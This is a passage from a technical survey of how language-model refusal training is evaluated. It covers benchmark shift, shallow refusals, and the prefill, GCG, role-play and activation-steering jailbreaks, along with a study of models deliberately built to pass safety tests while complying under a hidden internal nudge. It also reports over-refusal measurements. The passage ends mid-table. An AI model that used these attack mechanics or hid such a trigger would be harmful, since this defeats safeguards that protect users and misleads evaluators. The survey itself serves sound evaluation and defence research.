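Newer models also seem able to predict their own limits fairly well. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) reports that four frontier models could predict their own refusals well in clear cases, but their ability to distinguish requests they would refuse from those they would answer fell by 40–75% near the boundary. Reasoning can help a model use this ability. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes making models reason before answering as the easiest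 protection against the attack it studies.

An evaluator can test for unused knowledge by asking the model, in a separate conversation, whether each request is harmful, with the request's wording unchanged. If the model correctly labels a request harmful but answers it when asked directly, it didn't use that knowledge. If it labels a harmful request harmless, it probably failed to recognise the intent. The test should also include harmless requests, because a model that labels everything harmful would get every harmful request right.

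### Predicting the external rate

If evaluators could predict the external rate from the held-out rate, they would have less need for external benchmarks. Wang and colleagues use a well-known result by Ben-David and colleagues from 2006, which limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data. In simplified form, it is

$$\epsilon_{\text{external}}\le\epsilon_{\text{held-out}}+d+\lambda$$

The two ε terms are error rates, which here stand for harmful response rates. The divergence d measures how well the kind of model in use can distinguish the two sets of prompts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The joint-error term λ is the lowest combined error that any single model of that kind could achieve on both sets.

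The bound is too loose to predict a refusal rate. In the worked example, a simple classifier separated AdvBench from the training prompts with an AUC of 0.998. If its scores for each set follow bell curves of equal width, it can identify the source of about 98% of prompts, which would make d about 0.96. With a held-out rate of 5%, the upper bound on the external rate would then be 101% plus λ, which is above the maximum possible rate of 100%.

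A better estimate of d would use the model's internal representations, because only differences that affect its answers should matter. Wang and colleagues plotted these representations in two dimensions. Disguised harmful requests overlapped with harmless ones in the model trained on plain refusals, but were clearly separate from them in the models that resisted the disguises better. The plots fit the theory, but they don't provide a value of d that could predict a rate.

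Results from image classification are more encouraging. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on familiar and shifted data, including wildlife photographs and satellite images. For many of the shifts, accuracy on the two kinds of data was strongly correlated, so a model's accuracy on familiar images predicted its accuracy on shifted ones well. The correlation was weaker for some other shifts, such as certain artificial image distortions and one set of medical images.

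Researchers have not established a similar rule for refusals. Yang and colleagues came close, finding a rank correlation of 0.98 between held-out and average external rates. But they tested only nine versions of each of two models, all trained on safety data from the same source, and the correlation might not hold for models trained on different safety data.

SSP-Bench covers a wider range of models, but it compares fixed public tests with newly generated prompts, and neither is a held-out set. Deniz and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For the overall safety scores, τ was −0.02, so the fixed tests were no better than chance at predicting which of two models would do better on the new prompts.

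The overall score combined seven tests of refusal with two that checked whether the model's output contained harmful language. With the refusal tests alone, τ rose to 0.67, meaning that about five in six pairs of models ranked in the same order on the fixed and new prompts. Evaluators should therefore check that two tests measure the same behaviour before they blame a disagreement on distribution shift.

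Two tests can rank models in the same order but show very different gaps between them. Gemini 3 scored 93.1% on the fixed safety tests and 55.5% on the new prompts, while GPT-5 scored 95.6% and 96.9%. Deniz and colleagues chose new prompts that were difficult and on which models disagreed, so larger gaps are to be expected. But Yang and colleagues did not select prompts this way, and their DPO and IPO models still differed by 7.5 points on HarmBench after scoring within 0.3 points of each other on the held-out prompts.

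## Why a model that refuses fixed prompts can fail under attack, and the reverse

A fixed prompt tests whether a model refuses one version of a request. The result doesn't show how small a change to the prompt would make the model comply, so two models can do equally well on a benchmark and very differently under attack.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues call safety training shallow when it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. To measure this, they compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base versions, which have had no safety training. A jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote harmful answers to the 330 HEx-PHI prompts. At each position k in an answer y, the researchers then calculated how far apart the two versions' predictions for the next token were:

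$$D_k=\sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the chat and base models give every token the same probability. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer has started, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

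The opening words of a refusal similarly affect the rest of the answer. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the prompts, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help. Safety training can therefore produce a nearly perfect benchmark score by teaching a model little more than to begin with a refusal.

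The usual training methods do little to teach a model more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example refusals don't start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice in recovering from one.

DPO trains on complete harmful answers, but its loss depends only on each answer's total probability. If training makes the first token of a harmful answer 1,000 times less likely and doesn't change the later tokens' probabilities, the whole answer becomes 1,000 times less likely. The loss falls as much as it would if training spread the same reduction over 200 tokens.

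Shallow training explains why GCG searches for a string that makes the model start its answer by agreeing. It also explains why prefill attacks work, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer, and why an attacker can succeed by trying unusual sampling settings until the model happens not to refuse.

Qi and colleagues tested the explanation by training Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests to refuse even after starting a harmful response. Half the time, the training answer began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful response and then switched abruptly to a refusal. The rest of the time, it was an ordinary refusal.

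| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model remained about as helpful, with its win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Recovery training nearly eliminated the prefill failures, but GCG still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests, so shallowness probably only partly explains why GCG works.

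Further training can also undo shallow refusals quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained the original chat model on 100 harmful examples, its harmful response rate on HEx-PHI rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated this with a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to the original's, mainly for the first five tokens, the rate rose to only 4.6%.

### Suppression further into the answer

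Kumar and colleagues looked for deeper effects in their own models. For each token in an unsafe response, they measured how much training had lowered its probability:

$$\delta(t)=\log\pi_{\text{untrained}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{trained}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

They averaged δ over 200 unsafe responses from the held-out pairs. Between positions 20 and 100, the mean was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after Staged-Competence. With natural logarithms, this means a typical token became about 27 times less likely under standard DPO and about 8,100 times less likely under Staged-Competence.

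Their prefill attack supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model started generating just where this range begins. The attack succeeded 45.3% of the time against standard DPO and 22.6% against Staged-Competence, averaged over the three models. Kumar and colleagues suggest that deeper suppression explains the difference.

A drop in the probability of a harmful response may indicate protection against attack, but standard DPO made each token 27 times less likely and the prefill attack still succeeded almost half the time. Like preference accuracy, this measurement covers only one particular response, and the model may write a different harmful one. Training may also have made those tokens less likely for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a general change in style. Measuring δ on harmless answers would help show how much of the suppression is specific to unsafe text.

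A more direct test of depth is to start the model's reply with the first 5, 10, 20 and 40 tokens of a harmful answer and plot the rate of harmful responses at each length. If the rate jumps after a few tokens, the refusal was shallow.

### A single direction in the activations

Refusal can also be fragile because it depends on a small part of the model's internal state. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones and took the difference:

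$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing the part of the activations that lies along r made open chat models answer harmful requests, and adding r made the models refuse harmless ones. Abliteration, the kind of edit that produced the starting models in the worked example, builds on this finding.

If refusal depends on one direction, an attack only has to weaken the signal along that direction, without hiding the meaning of the request. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial strings can do this. Two models could both refuse every plain request on a benchmark, and so get the same score, even if one model's signal is only just strong enough and the other's is very hard to weaken.

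Later work has complicated this account. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal. This fits the earlier evidence that models don't always use the information they encode.

The other complication concerns models that reason in writing before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. The researchers pushed the model's activations away from refusal and varied how they handled its written reasoning.

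| Activations pushed? | Reasoning | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten during the push | 94% |
| No | Copied from the pushed model | 48% |

The push worked much better without the original reasoning, so that reasoning evidently reinforced the refusal. Reasoning could also undermine the refusal. When the researchers stopped pushing but kept the reasoning the model had written under the push, it still answered almost half the requests.

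So refusal in this model doesn't depend only on the direction. But changing that direction alone still broke refusal on 94% of requests once the change could also affect the reasoning. The study covers a single model, and an attacker who can only send text can't edit activations directly.

### Instructions that compete with refusal

Wei and colleagues proposed both mismatched generalisation and competing objectives as causes of jailbreaks. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that brings these objectives into conflict.

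For example, the prompt may tell the model to begin by agreeing enthusiastically, or forbid common refusal phrases. Either instruction would be harmless in another context, and the model has been trained extensively to follow instructions like these. If the model complies, it skips the opening where refusals usually happen. Its training on ordinary text then makes it more likely to continue in a way that matches the agreeable start.

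*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a more elaborate prompt, which casts the model as a boastful expert who never opens with a refusal and whose readers see any hesitation as ignorance. The model would normally stay in character or refuse when asked, but here it can't do both.

More examples of harmful requests don't necessarily resolve such a conflict, because the model may already be able to refuse the request and to follow the instruction. It has to learn which takes priority. Wei and colleagues think the conflict probably comes from the training objective, so a larger model or dataset would not remove it.

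Evaluators can test for competing objectives by adding the same instruction to harmful and harmless requests. A model with the right priorities follows the instruction only when the request is harmless. A neutral instruction, such as to answer in a table, serves as a control. If the model complies with harmful requests just as often when given the neutral instruction, the cause may be the longer or less familiar prompt rather than the conflict between objectives.

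### Models that refuse alike but resist differently

Most benchmark prompts contain no competing instruction and leave the model to write its own opening. They can therefore miss large differences in how well models resist attack. Meade, Patel and Reddy found such differences between models trained on preferences and models trained only on demonstrations, meaning example answers to copy. The journal version of their work is *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), and an earlier version reports these harmful response rates, averaged over five sets of plain requests:

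| Model | Safety training | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Preferences | 0.0% |
| Starling-7B-β | Preferences | 1.0% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Demonstrations by Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.2% |
| Saferpaca-7B | Demonstrations, a few hundred about safety | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign-7B | Demonstrations generated from written guidelines | 4.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Demonstrations by a larger model | 12.0% |
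| Koala-7B | Demonstrations by larger models | 20.4% |

Even without an attack, Vicuna and Koala are clearly less safe than the other models, which are hard to tell apart. Meade and colleagues then ran GCG on each model, using 25 AdvBench requests and three searches. They counted only the increase in harmful answers over the rate without an attack. The attack reached high success rates within the first few steps against DistilLlama2, Saferpaca, SelfAlign and Vicuna. The two models trained on preferences took much longer to break, and the results varied widely between searches.

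The most informative case is DistilLlama2, which Meade and colleagues made by training the base version of Llama 2 7B on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. It refused almost exactly as often as the Chat model, but GCG jailbroke it far sooner, so copying a model's refusals evidently doesn't copy its resistance to attack.

It is less clear that preference training caused the difference. Some of the models trained on preferences had also been through extensive red-teaming, in which people search for harmful behaviour so that developers can correct it. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that attacks on Tulu 3 became more successful after DPO.

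Slow progress by an attack also does not prove that a model is robust. Zou and colleagues had broken Llama 2 7B Chat on most new requests with a single string, although they counted successes by phrase matching. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours at most, and two of their three searches on the larger Llama 2 13B Chat found nothing that worked.

### Models built to pass

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, set out to build models that normally refuse harmful requests but need only a small internal change to comply. They started from three small chat models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For each model, they chose a fixed shift in the activations at a middle layer, about 6% of the activations' usual size, toward a harmful version of the same model.

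They then trained each model so that, without the nudge, it refused harmful requests and otherwise behaved like the original, but complied with them when the nudge was present. The table compares the original and altered models. Except in the last row, each figure is the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Test | Gemma: original / altered | Llama: original / altered | Qwen: original / altered |
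|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 13 / 5 |
| Fixed nudge | 0 / 96 | 8 / 83 | 17 / 88 |
| Nudge found by a new search | 3 / 54 | 9 / 86 | 48 / 82 |
| Steps of harmful training until 80% comply | 10 / 5 | 17 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

On plain requests, the altered models looked at least as safe as the originals. A classifier trained on the original models' activations to separate refusals from harmful answers also couldn't tell the two sets of models apart. The search in the third row was not given the direction used in training, so the weakness was not limited to one exact nudge, though random nudges of the same size rarely worked.

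With ready-made jailbreak prompts, the altered Llama model was easier to jailbreak than its original, while the altered Gemma model was harder. An evaluator with both versions of Llama might have noticed the difference, but the prompts would not have been a reliable way to identify the altered models.

Jiang and colleagues also ran GCG on the two Llama models, using 25 requests. It got harmful answers to 52% of the requests from the altered model and 16% from the original. In the runs where the model's answer began with the target opening, GCG took a median of 21 steps on the altered model and 166 on the original. An attacker who could only add text to the prompt could therefore exploit the weakness, at least in this model.

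The result for the original Llama model also suggests a limit to the idea of shallow refusal. GCG got the model to begin with the target opening on 22 of the 25 requests, but only four led to a harmful answer. The model could apparently agree to help and still not provide anything harmful.

The study proves that such models can exist but doesn't show that they are common. Jiang and colleagues tested five released models, one of which had its safety training removed. Of the other four, only Qwen2.5-7B showed a statistically clear weakness, complying with 16 of 60 requests under a directed nudge and 8 under a random one. Still, the altered models show that we cannot, in general, infer robustness from refusals on fixed prompts.

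### Another distribution shift or a separate flaw?

Adversarial prompts may succeed because they are unlike the safety training data, a failure known as mismatched generalisation. An attack would then be a fast way to find gaps in that data, and wider coverage should help. Alternatively, the model may represent its input in a flawed way, in which case an attacker will keep finding failures however varied the data becomes.

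Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, argue that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in models' representations. They combined 33 jailbreak methods with the 313 StrongREJECT requests to make 10,329 prompts, then ran each prompt ten times on each of 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

They defined a jailbreak's strength on one model as the average harmfulness score of its ten answers, and then checked how well this predicted whether the same prompt would work on another model. To compare two models' representations, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 others each model placed closest to each prompt. If G and G′ are the resulting sets of neighbouring pairs, the similarity of the models is

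$$m=\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

When two models were very similar by this measure, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. For less similar models, the prediction was sometimes good and sometimes poor.

Similar models may have had similar safety training, which could explain this correlation. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly. They trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with the student's own refusals so that it would stay safe. When Qwen2.5-14B was trained on Gemma 2 27B's answers, for instance, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher.

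The student had never seen the teacher respond to a harmful request, so it couldn't have directly copied gaps in the teacher's refusals. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in the representations that models share. They recommend safeguards outside the model, such as filters, although Nasr and colleagues also got past the filters they tested.

The experiment is good evidence that similar representations lead to shared weaknesses, but it doesn't show why the teacher was weak. Training changed only the student, making it more useful for finding attacks that already worked on the teacher. Those attacks might work because of gaps in the teacher's safety training. The two explanations also overlap. If a model represents a disguised harmful request much like a harmless one, the problem is both a flaw in its representations and a failure to generalise.

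The kind of attack also seems to matter. Meade and colleagues found that GCG strings often failed to transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. Most of the jailbreaks in StrongREJECT disguise the request in a readable or systematic way, such as through role play or translation. These disguises may exploit weaknesses that many models share, while an optimised string may depend on details of one model.

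It would help settle the dispute to train each of two pretrained models separately on each of two safety datasets that cover different disguises for harmful requests. If coverage is the main cause, models trained on the same safety data should fail on the same attacks. If representations matter more, models with the same pretraining should fail on the same attacks.

In the other experiment, researchers would train a model on more and more kinds of attack and, each time, search for failures using a kind they had left out. If the coverage explanation is right, these searches will become steadily less successful. If each search finds failures about as easily as before, the added data has not fixed the underlying problem. Both experiments need harmless prompts in the same forms, since a model that refuses everything unfamiliar would appear to support the coverage explanation.

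### Robust to one attack only

Training a model against attacks can produce the reverse pattern, in which it does well on the adversarial test and badly elsewhere. GCG, for example, does not change the request itself, so a model that resists it may still answer a request rewritten as a film scene.

In *HarmBench*, for example, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against GCG and kept updating the attack strings so that it always faced fresh ones. One part of the loss made refusals more likely, and another directly lowered the probability of the response openings that GCG tries to produce.

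GCG then succeeded much less often than against Llama 2's chat models. But PAIR and similar methods, which rewrite requests in ordinary language, still often broke the new model. Those methods don't need the opening that the training had suppressed.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a safety-trained Qwen3-4B, which was harder to break with PAIR but easier to break with a short GCG attack. Developers who test only the kind of attack they trained on could miss either failure.

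### Training for consistency

Consistency training is meant to give broader protection by teaching a model to ignore whatever an attacker adds to a request. Each training pair contains a plain harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak. If the model refuses the plain request, that refusal becomes the training target for the jailbreak version.

Irpan and colleagues compared two forms of this training. In one, the model learns to give the disguised prompt the same answer it gave the plain one. In the other, it learns to produce similar activations for both prompts over the closing text they share. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two tests of jailbreaks and two of harmless prompts that look harmful.

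| Training | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Matching activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On ClearHarm, one of the jailbreak tests, matching answers reduced the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also refused more harmless prompts, though the researchers had not included any examples meant to prevent this. The test mixed jailbreak methods from the training data with new ones, so the 2.9% does not measure the success rate of unfamiliar attacks alone.

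Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, made a harder test. They also changed the training. Instead of copying a fixed set of refusals, the model writes its own answer to the disguised prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores each token. For token t of the answer, the difference is

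$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where x̃ is the disguised prompt, x is the plain one and π_T is the frozen copy. Training reduces the average difference, so the model becomes less likely to write tokens that the frozen copy finds improbable after the plain request. Because the model practises on its own answers, it also learns from its current mistakes.

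The researchers trained on 100 HarmBench requests with PAIR jailbreaks and tested on 100 others. They first used a fixed set of jailbreaks, then trained a separate attacking model against each version using reinforcement learning. These are the attack success rates for the two Qwen models:

| Model and attack | Copying fixed answers | Practising on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fixed jailbreaks | 0% | 0% |
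| Qwen3-8B, fixed jailbreaks | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained attacker | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained attacker | 4% | 1% |

For Qwen3-4B, the fixed jailbreaks did not reveal the difference found with the trained attacker. They were also a weak test of the three untrained models in the study, succeeding only 32% to 38% of the time, while the trained attackers averaged 97%. On Qwen3-8B, the difference between 4% and 1% could easily be due to chance.

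DistilLlama2 learned to refuse by copying another model's answers, and it may have been weak partly because it missed the advantage of practising on its own. But it also differed from Llama 2 7B Chat in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A model with a rate near zero may still be vulnerable to other attacks. The attackers, like PAIR, wrote prompts in ordinary language, so the test did not cover GCG strings or prefill. Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to learn from, so an attacker trained against a model that almost never complies may miss weaknesses that another method would find.

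Both forms of training made the third model, gpt-oss-20b, about equally resistant to the attacker. But the version trained to copy fixed answers fell below 10% accuracy on all three capability tests, which covered science, mathematics and following instructions. Han and colleagues also found that it refused far more harmless requests than the version that had practised on its own answers. An evaluator who looked only at the attack success rate would have rated the two versions about the same.

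### The precedent from image classification

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem earlier in image classifiers. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* examines whether classifiers that cope well with artificial changes, such as added noise or adversarial pixel changes, also cope better with natural ones, such as a newly collected set of photographs.

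Better classifiers tend to do better on every test, so the researchers first had to allow for ordinary accuracy. They defined a classifier's effective robustness as

$$\rho=a_{\text{shifted}}-\beta(a_{\text{standard}})$$

Here a is accuracy, and β gives the accuracy expected on shifted images for a given standard accuracy. Suppose classifiers with 75% accuracy on the standard test usually score 63% on new photographs. One that scores 66% instead has an effective robustness of 3 points.

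Among 204 classifiers, those robust to artificial changes often had little or no effective robustness to natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but did not close the gap.

GCG strings resemble the artificial image changes because a fixed procedure, in this case a search, produces them, while rewording by users is closer to a natural shift. The analogy is imperfect, since rewording can change what the user is asking for, whereas a new photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Researchers could test the analogy by comparing many language models on attack strings and on reworded requests, after adjusting for how often each model fails on the plain versions.

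The evidence from language models is mixed so far. The HarmBench model fits the pattern, because training against adversarial strings did not protect it from attacks that rewrite the request. Qi and colleagues' recovery training carried over from prefill attacks to GCG and unusual sampling settings, even though it used only artificial examples. But all three attacks work by getting past the opening of a refusal, so we can't infer from success against them how the model would respond to a harmful request in unfamiliar words.

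## Turning three results into one verdict

A developer who has tested a model in all three ways still has to decide whether to release it. The pattern of passes and failures helps the developer find problems with the model or with one of the tests. Whether the model is safe enough also depends on who will use it and what they could do with a harmful answer.

### Reading the pattern

Before testing, the evaluator should set the highest acceptable rate of harmful answers for each test. A model passes a test if the whole confidence interval for its rate is below that limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the evaluator needs more prompts. With a limit of 5%, for example, 12 harmful answers to 400 prompts are inconclusive because the interval runs from 1.7% to 5.2%.

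The table covers the eight possible patterns. An artefact is a fault in the testing that could produce the pattern by itself. The last column gives the experiment to run after the evaluator rules out that artefact.

| Held-out | External | Attack | Likeliest reading | Rule out first | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The model withstands the attacks tried | Weak attack | Adaptive attack with a larger budget |
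| Pass | Pass | Fail | The model refuses plain requests, but its refusals are fragile | Judge that counts garbled answers as harmful | Prefill attacks of several lengths |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Refusals don't extend beyond the training source | Metric: preference accuracy used for the held-out test | Prompts that vary wording and intent separately |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | As above, but the attack used easier requests | Weak attack | The same attack on the external prompts |
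| Fail | Pass | Pass | The training source has harder requests than the benchmark | Metric: preference accuracy with inverted labels | The same attack on the held-out prompts |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | The model learned the benchmark, not the behaviour | Contamination | Comparison of harm types in the two prompt sets |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | The model is unsafe, or resists only this attack | Weak attack that garbles the answers | A different attack on the same requests |
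| Fail | Fail | Fail | Safety training barely worked | Judge that flags safe partial answers | A test on the training prompts |

An evaluator should be suspicious of the results if a model fails on plain external prompts but passes under attack, because an attacker can always send the plain request. The evaluator should also be suspicious if the model fails on held-out prompts but passes on external ones, which is unusual because its training covered prompts like the held-out ones.

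### Two patterns worked through

The numbers in both examples are invented. The limits are 5% for the held-out and external tests and 20% for the attack.

The first model gives harmful answers to 8 of 400 held-out prompts (2%) and 72 of 400 external prompts (18%). The GCG attack succeeds on 24 of 200 requests from another collection (12%). The model therefore passes the held-out and adversarial tests but fails the external one.

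The evaluator first sends the 200 requests without the attack strings. Suppose 10 get harmful answers (5%). The strings more than double that rate, so the attack has some effect, and these requests must be easier for the model to refuse than the external prompts. The evaluator then runs GCG on 200 of the external prompts, and 104 get harmful answers (52%), so the model also fails under attack on comparable requests. Its developers should start with more varied training data, because the model already fails on new requests without attack strings.

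If the first check had instead found harmful answers to 36 of the 200 bare requests (18%), the strings would have lowered the rate, probably by garbling some of the answers. The evaluator would then need to fix the attack. Until then, it would be fairer to count a request as broken if it gets a harmful answer with or without the string.

The second model gives harmful answers to 44 of 400 held-out prompts (11%), 3 of 400 prompts from an old public benchmark (0.75%) and 120 of 200 requests under attack (60%). The low benchmark rate suggests contamination, so the evaluator writes 200 new prompts that match the benchmark in style, harm types and difficulty.

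If 20 of the new prompts (10%) get harmful answers, the model had probably seen the old prompts in training, and it really fails all three tests. If only two do, contamination is unlikely, and the training source probably contains harder requests. Comparing harm types would help show which requests are harder.

### Why an average misleads

These two imaginary models have the same mean rate of harmful answers:

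| | Held-out | External | Attack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 2% | 57% | 20% |
| Model B | 12% | 18% | 30% | 20% |

Model A is better for a company's internal assistant, where a harmful request is likely to be a plain one from an employee. Model B is better where most people who want harmful answers will use an attack. If w is the share of harmful requests that come with an attack, the expected rate of harmful answers is

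$$(1-w)\,R_Q+w\,R_{\text{adv}}$$

This is 2% for model A and 18% for model B when nobody uses an attack. The two are equal when w is about 37%.

The formula excludes the held-out rate because users' requests don't usually come from the same source as the training prompts. The rate therefore seldom estimates a risk, though it helps explain failures. A simple mean of the three rates would give it a third of the weight, even though developers can often lower it by training longer on the same kind of data.

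Averaging more benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, analyses the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. It identifies three interpretable factors, including refusal strictness and truthfulness, and warns that benchmarks duplicate one another. An average therefore gives the most weight to whatever most of the benchmarks measure.

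### Three other rules

One alternative is to set a separate limit for each test and require the model to meet all of them. A good result on one test then can't compensate for a bad one on another. The limits need justification, though, and this rule gives no way to choose between two models that both pass.

Another option is to judge the model by its worst result. This is simple and cautious, but the worst result is usually the adversarial one, so the other two rarely affect the verdict. It also favours developers who run weak attacks.

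The third is to weight the results by a stated threat model, an account of who might misuse the model, how, and with what consequences. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, similarly recommends that evaluations of dangerous capabilities assess how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm. The weights will be partly guesswork, but readers can see them and substitute their own.

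### A closed chat service

Suppose a chat service receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, 500 of which use an attack. Model A would give 190 harmful answers to plain requests and 285 under attack, or 475 in total. Model B would give 1,710 and 150, or 1,860 in total.

But people who go to the trouble of an attack may want more dangerous information. If each successful attack does more than about 11 times as much harm as a harmful answer to a plain request, model B is the better choice.

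The three rules lead to different verdicts on the same numbers. Both models fail under separate thresholds with the limits from the worked patterns. B ranks higher under the worst-result rule, while A ranks higher under the threat model unless attacks are much more harmful than plain requests.

For a closed service, it is probably best to start by setting a separate limit for each of the three results, then use a threat model to choose among the models that pass. The developer should test the whole service, including any filters, because that is what users can reach. The developer should also repeat the calculation with a higher share of attacks, since one working jailbreak posted online could quickly raise that share.

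The limits should also differ by type of harm. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, getting help with biological misuse took five hours and getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. A single rate would hide that difference.

### An open-weight release

The developer of an open-weight model can't suspend a user's account or withdraw the weights after release. Anyone who downloads the model can also run it without its filters. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

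The worst-result rule suits this situation better than an average, but none of the three tests covers edits to the weights. Models A and B would probably both answer most harmful requests after an edit like the one that produced the abliterated copies in the worked example, so the difference between 57% and 30% hardly matters against a capable attacker.

For the most severe harms, the developer should therefore assume that the refusals will fail. The decision then depends on what the model can do without them, and on how much that adds to what people can already do with other tools.

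The external rate is still useful for less severe harms. Many businesses will run the model as released, and their customers will mostly send it plain requests. Separate limits on that rate and on over-refusal protect those customers, though neither limit will stop someone who edits the weights.

### Three public evaluations from 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of common adversarial techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). It covers harms that almost everyone condemns and omits areas where the right response is a matter of judgment.

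The index averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. If refusals counted twice as much, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 99% of harmless ones would score 93, the same as a model that refused 99% and answered 81%. A buyer would need to see both rates to choose between them.

*FORTRESS* (2025), one of the evaluations the index draws on, shows how far apart the two rates can be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of 14 out of 100 and an over-refusal score of 22, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 for risk and 1 for over-refusal. These are old models, but Scale AI still shows the two scores separately on its FORTRESS leaderboard, ranking models by risk and giving over-refusal in parentheses.

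The Safety Index is mainly an external test, with an adversarial part added. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces and runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. This reflects what a motivated attacker can access. But it can compare one company's model and filters with another company's model alone, so the scores don't isolate the effect of safety training.

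The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, is closer to an adversarial test. It uses single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks to seek help with chemical and biological weapons, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, this was 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological misuse with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Because these rates are per attempt, evaluators should also report the success rate after many attempts at the same request.

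Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they are less likely than public benchmark items to end up in training data, but this means outside researchers can't inspect them. The company finds new attacks through public contests. In one that ran in late November 2026, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, instead estimates the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe a toolkit of 67 techniques, such as role play, encodings and made-up conversation histories. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose.

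A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area, such as explosives or cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers tried every combination on eight requests per area, then ran the promising ones on 24 more, and ran those that still looked promising on the full set.

These are the results of the random search on four flagship models of July 2026:

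| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 |
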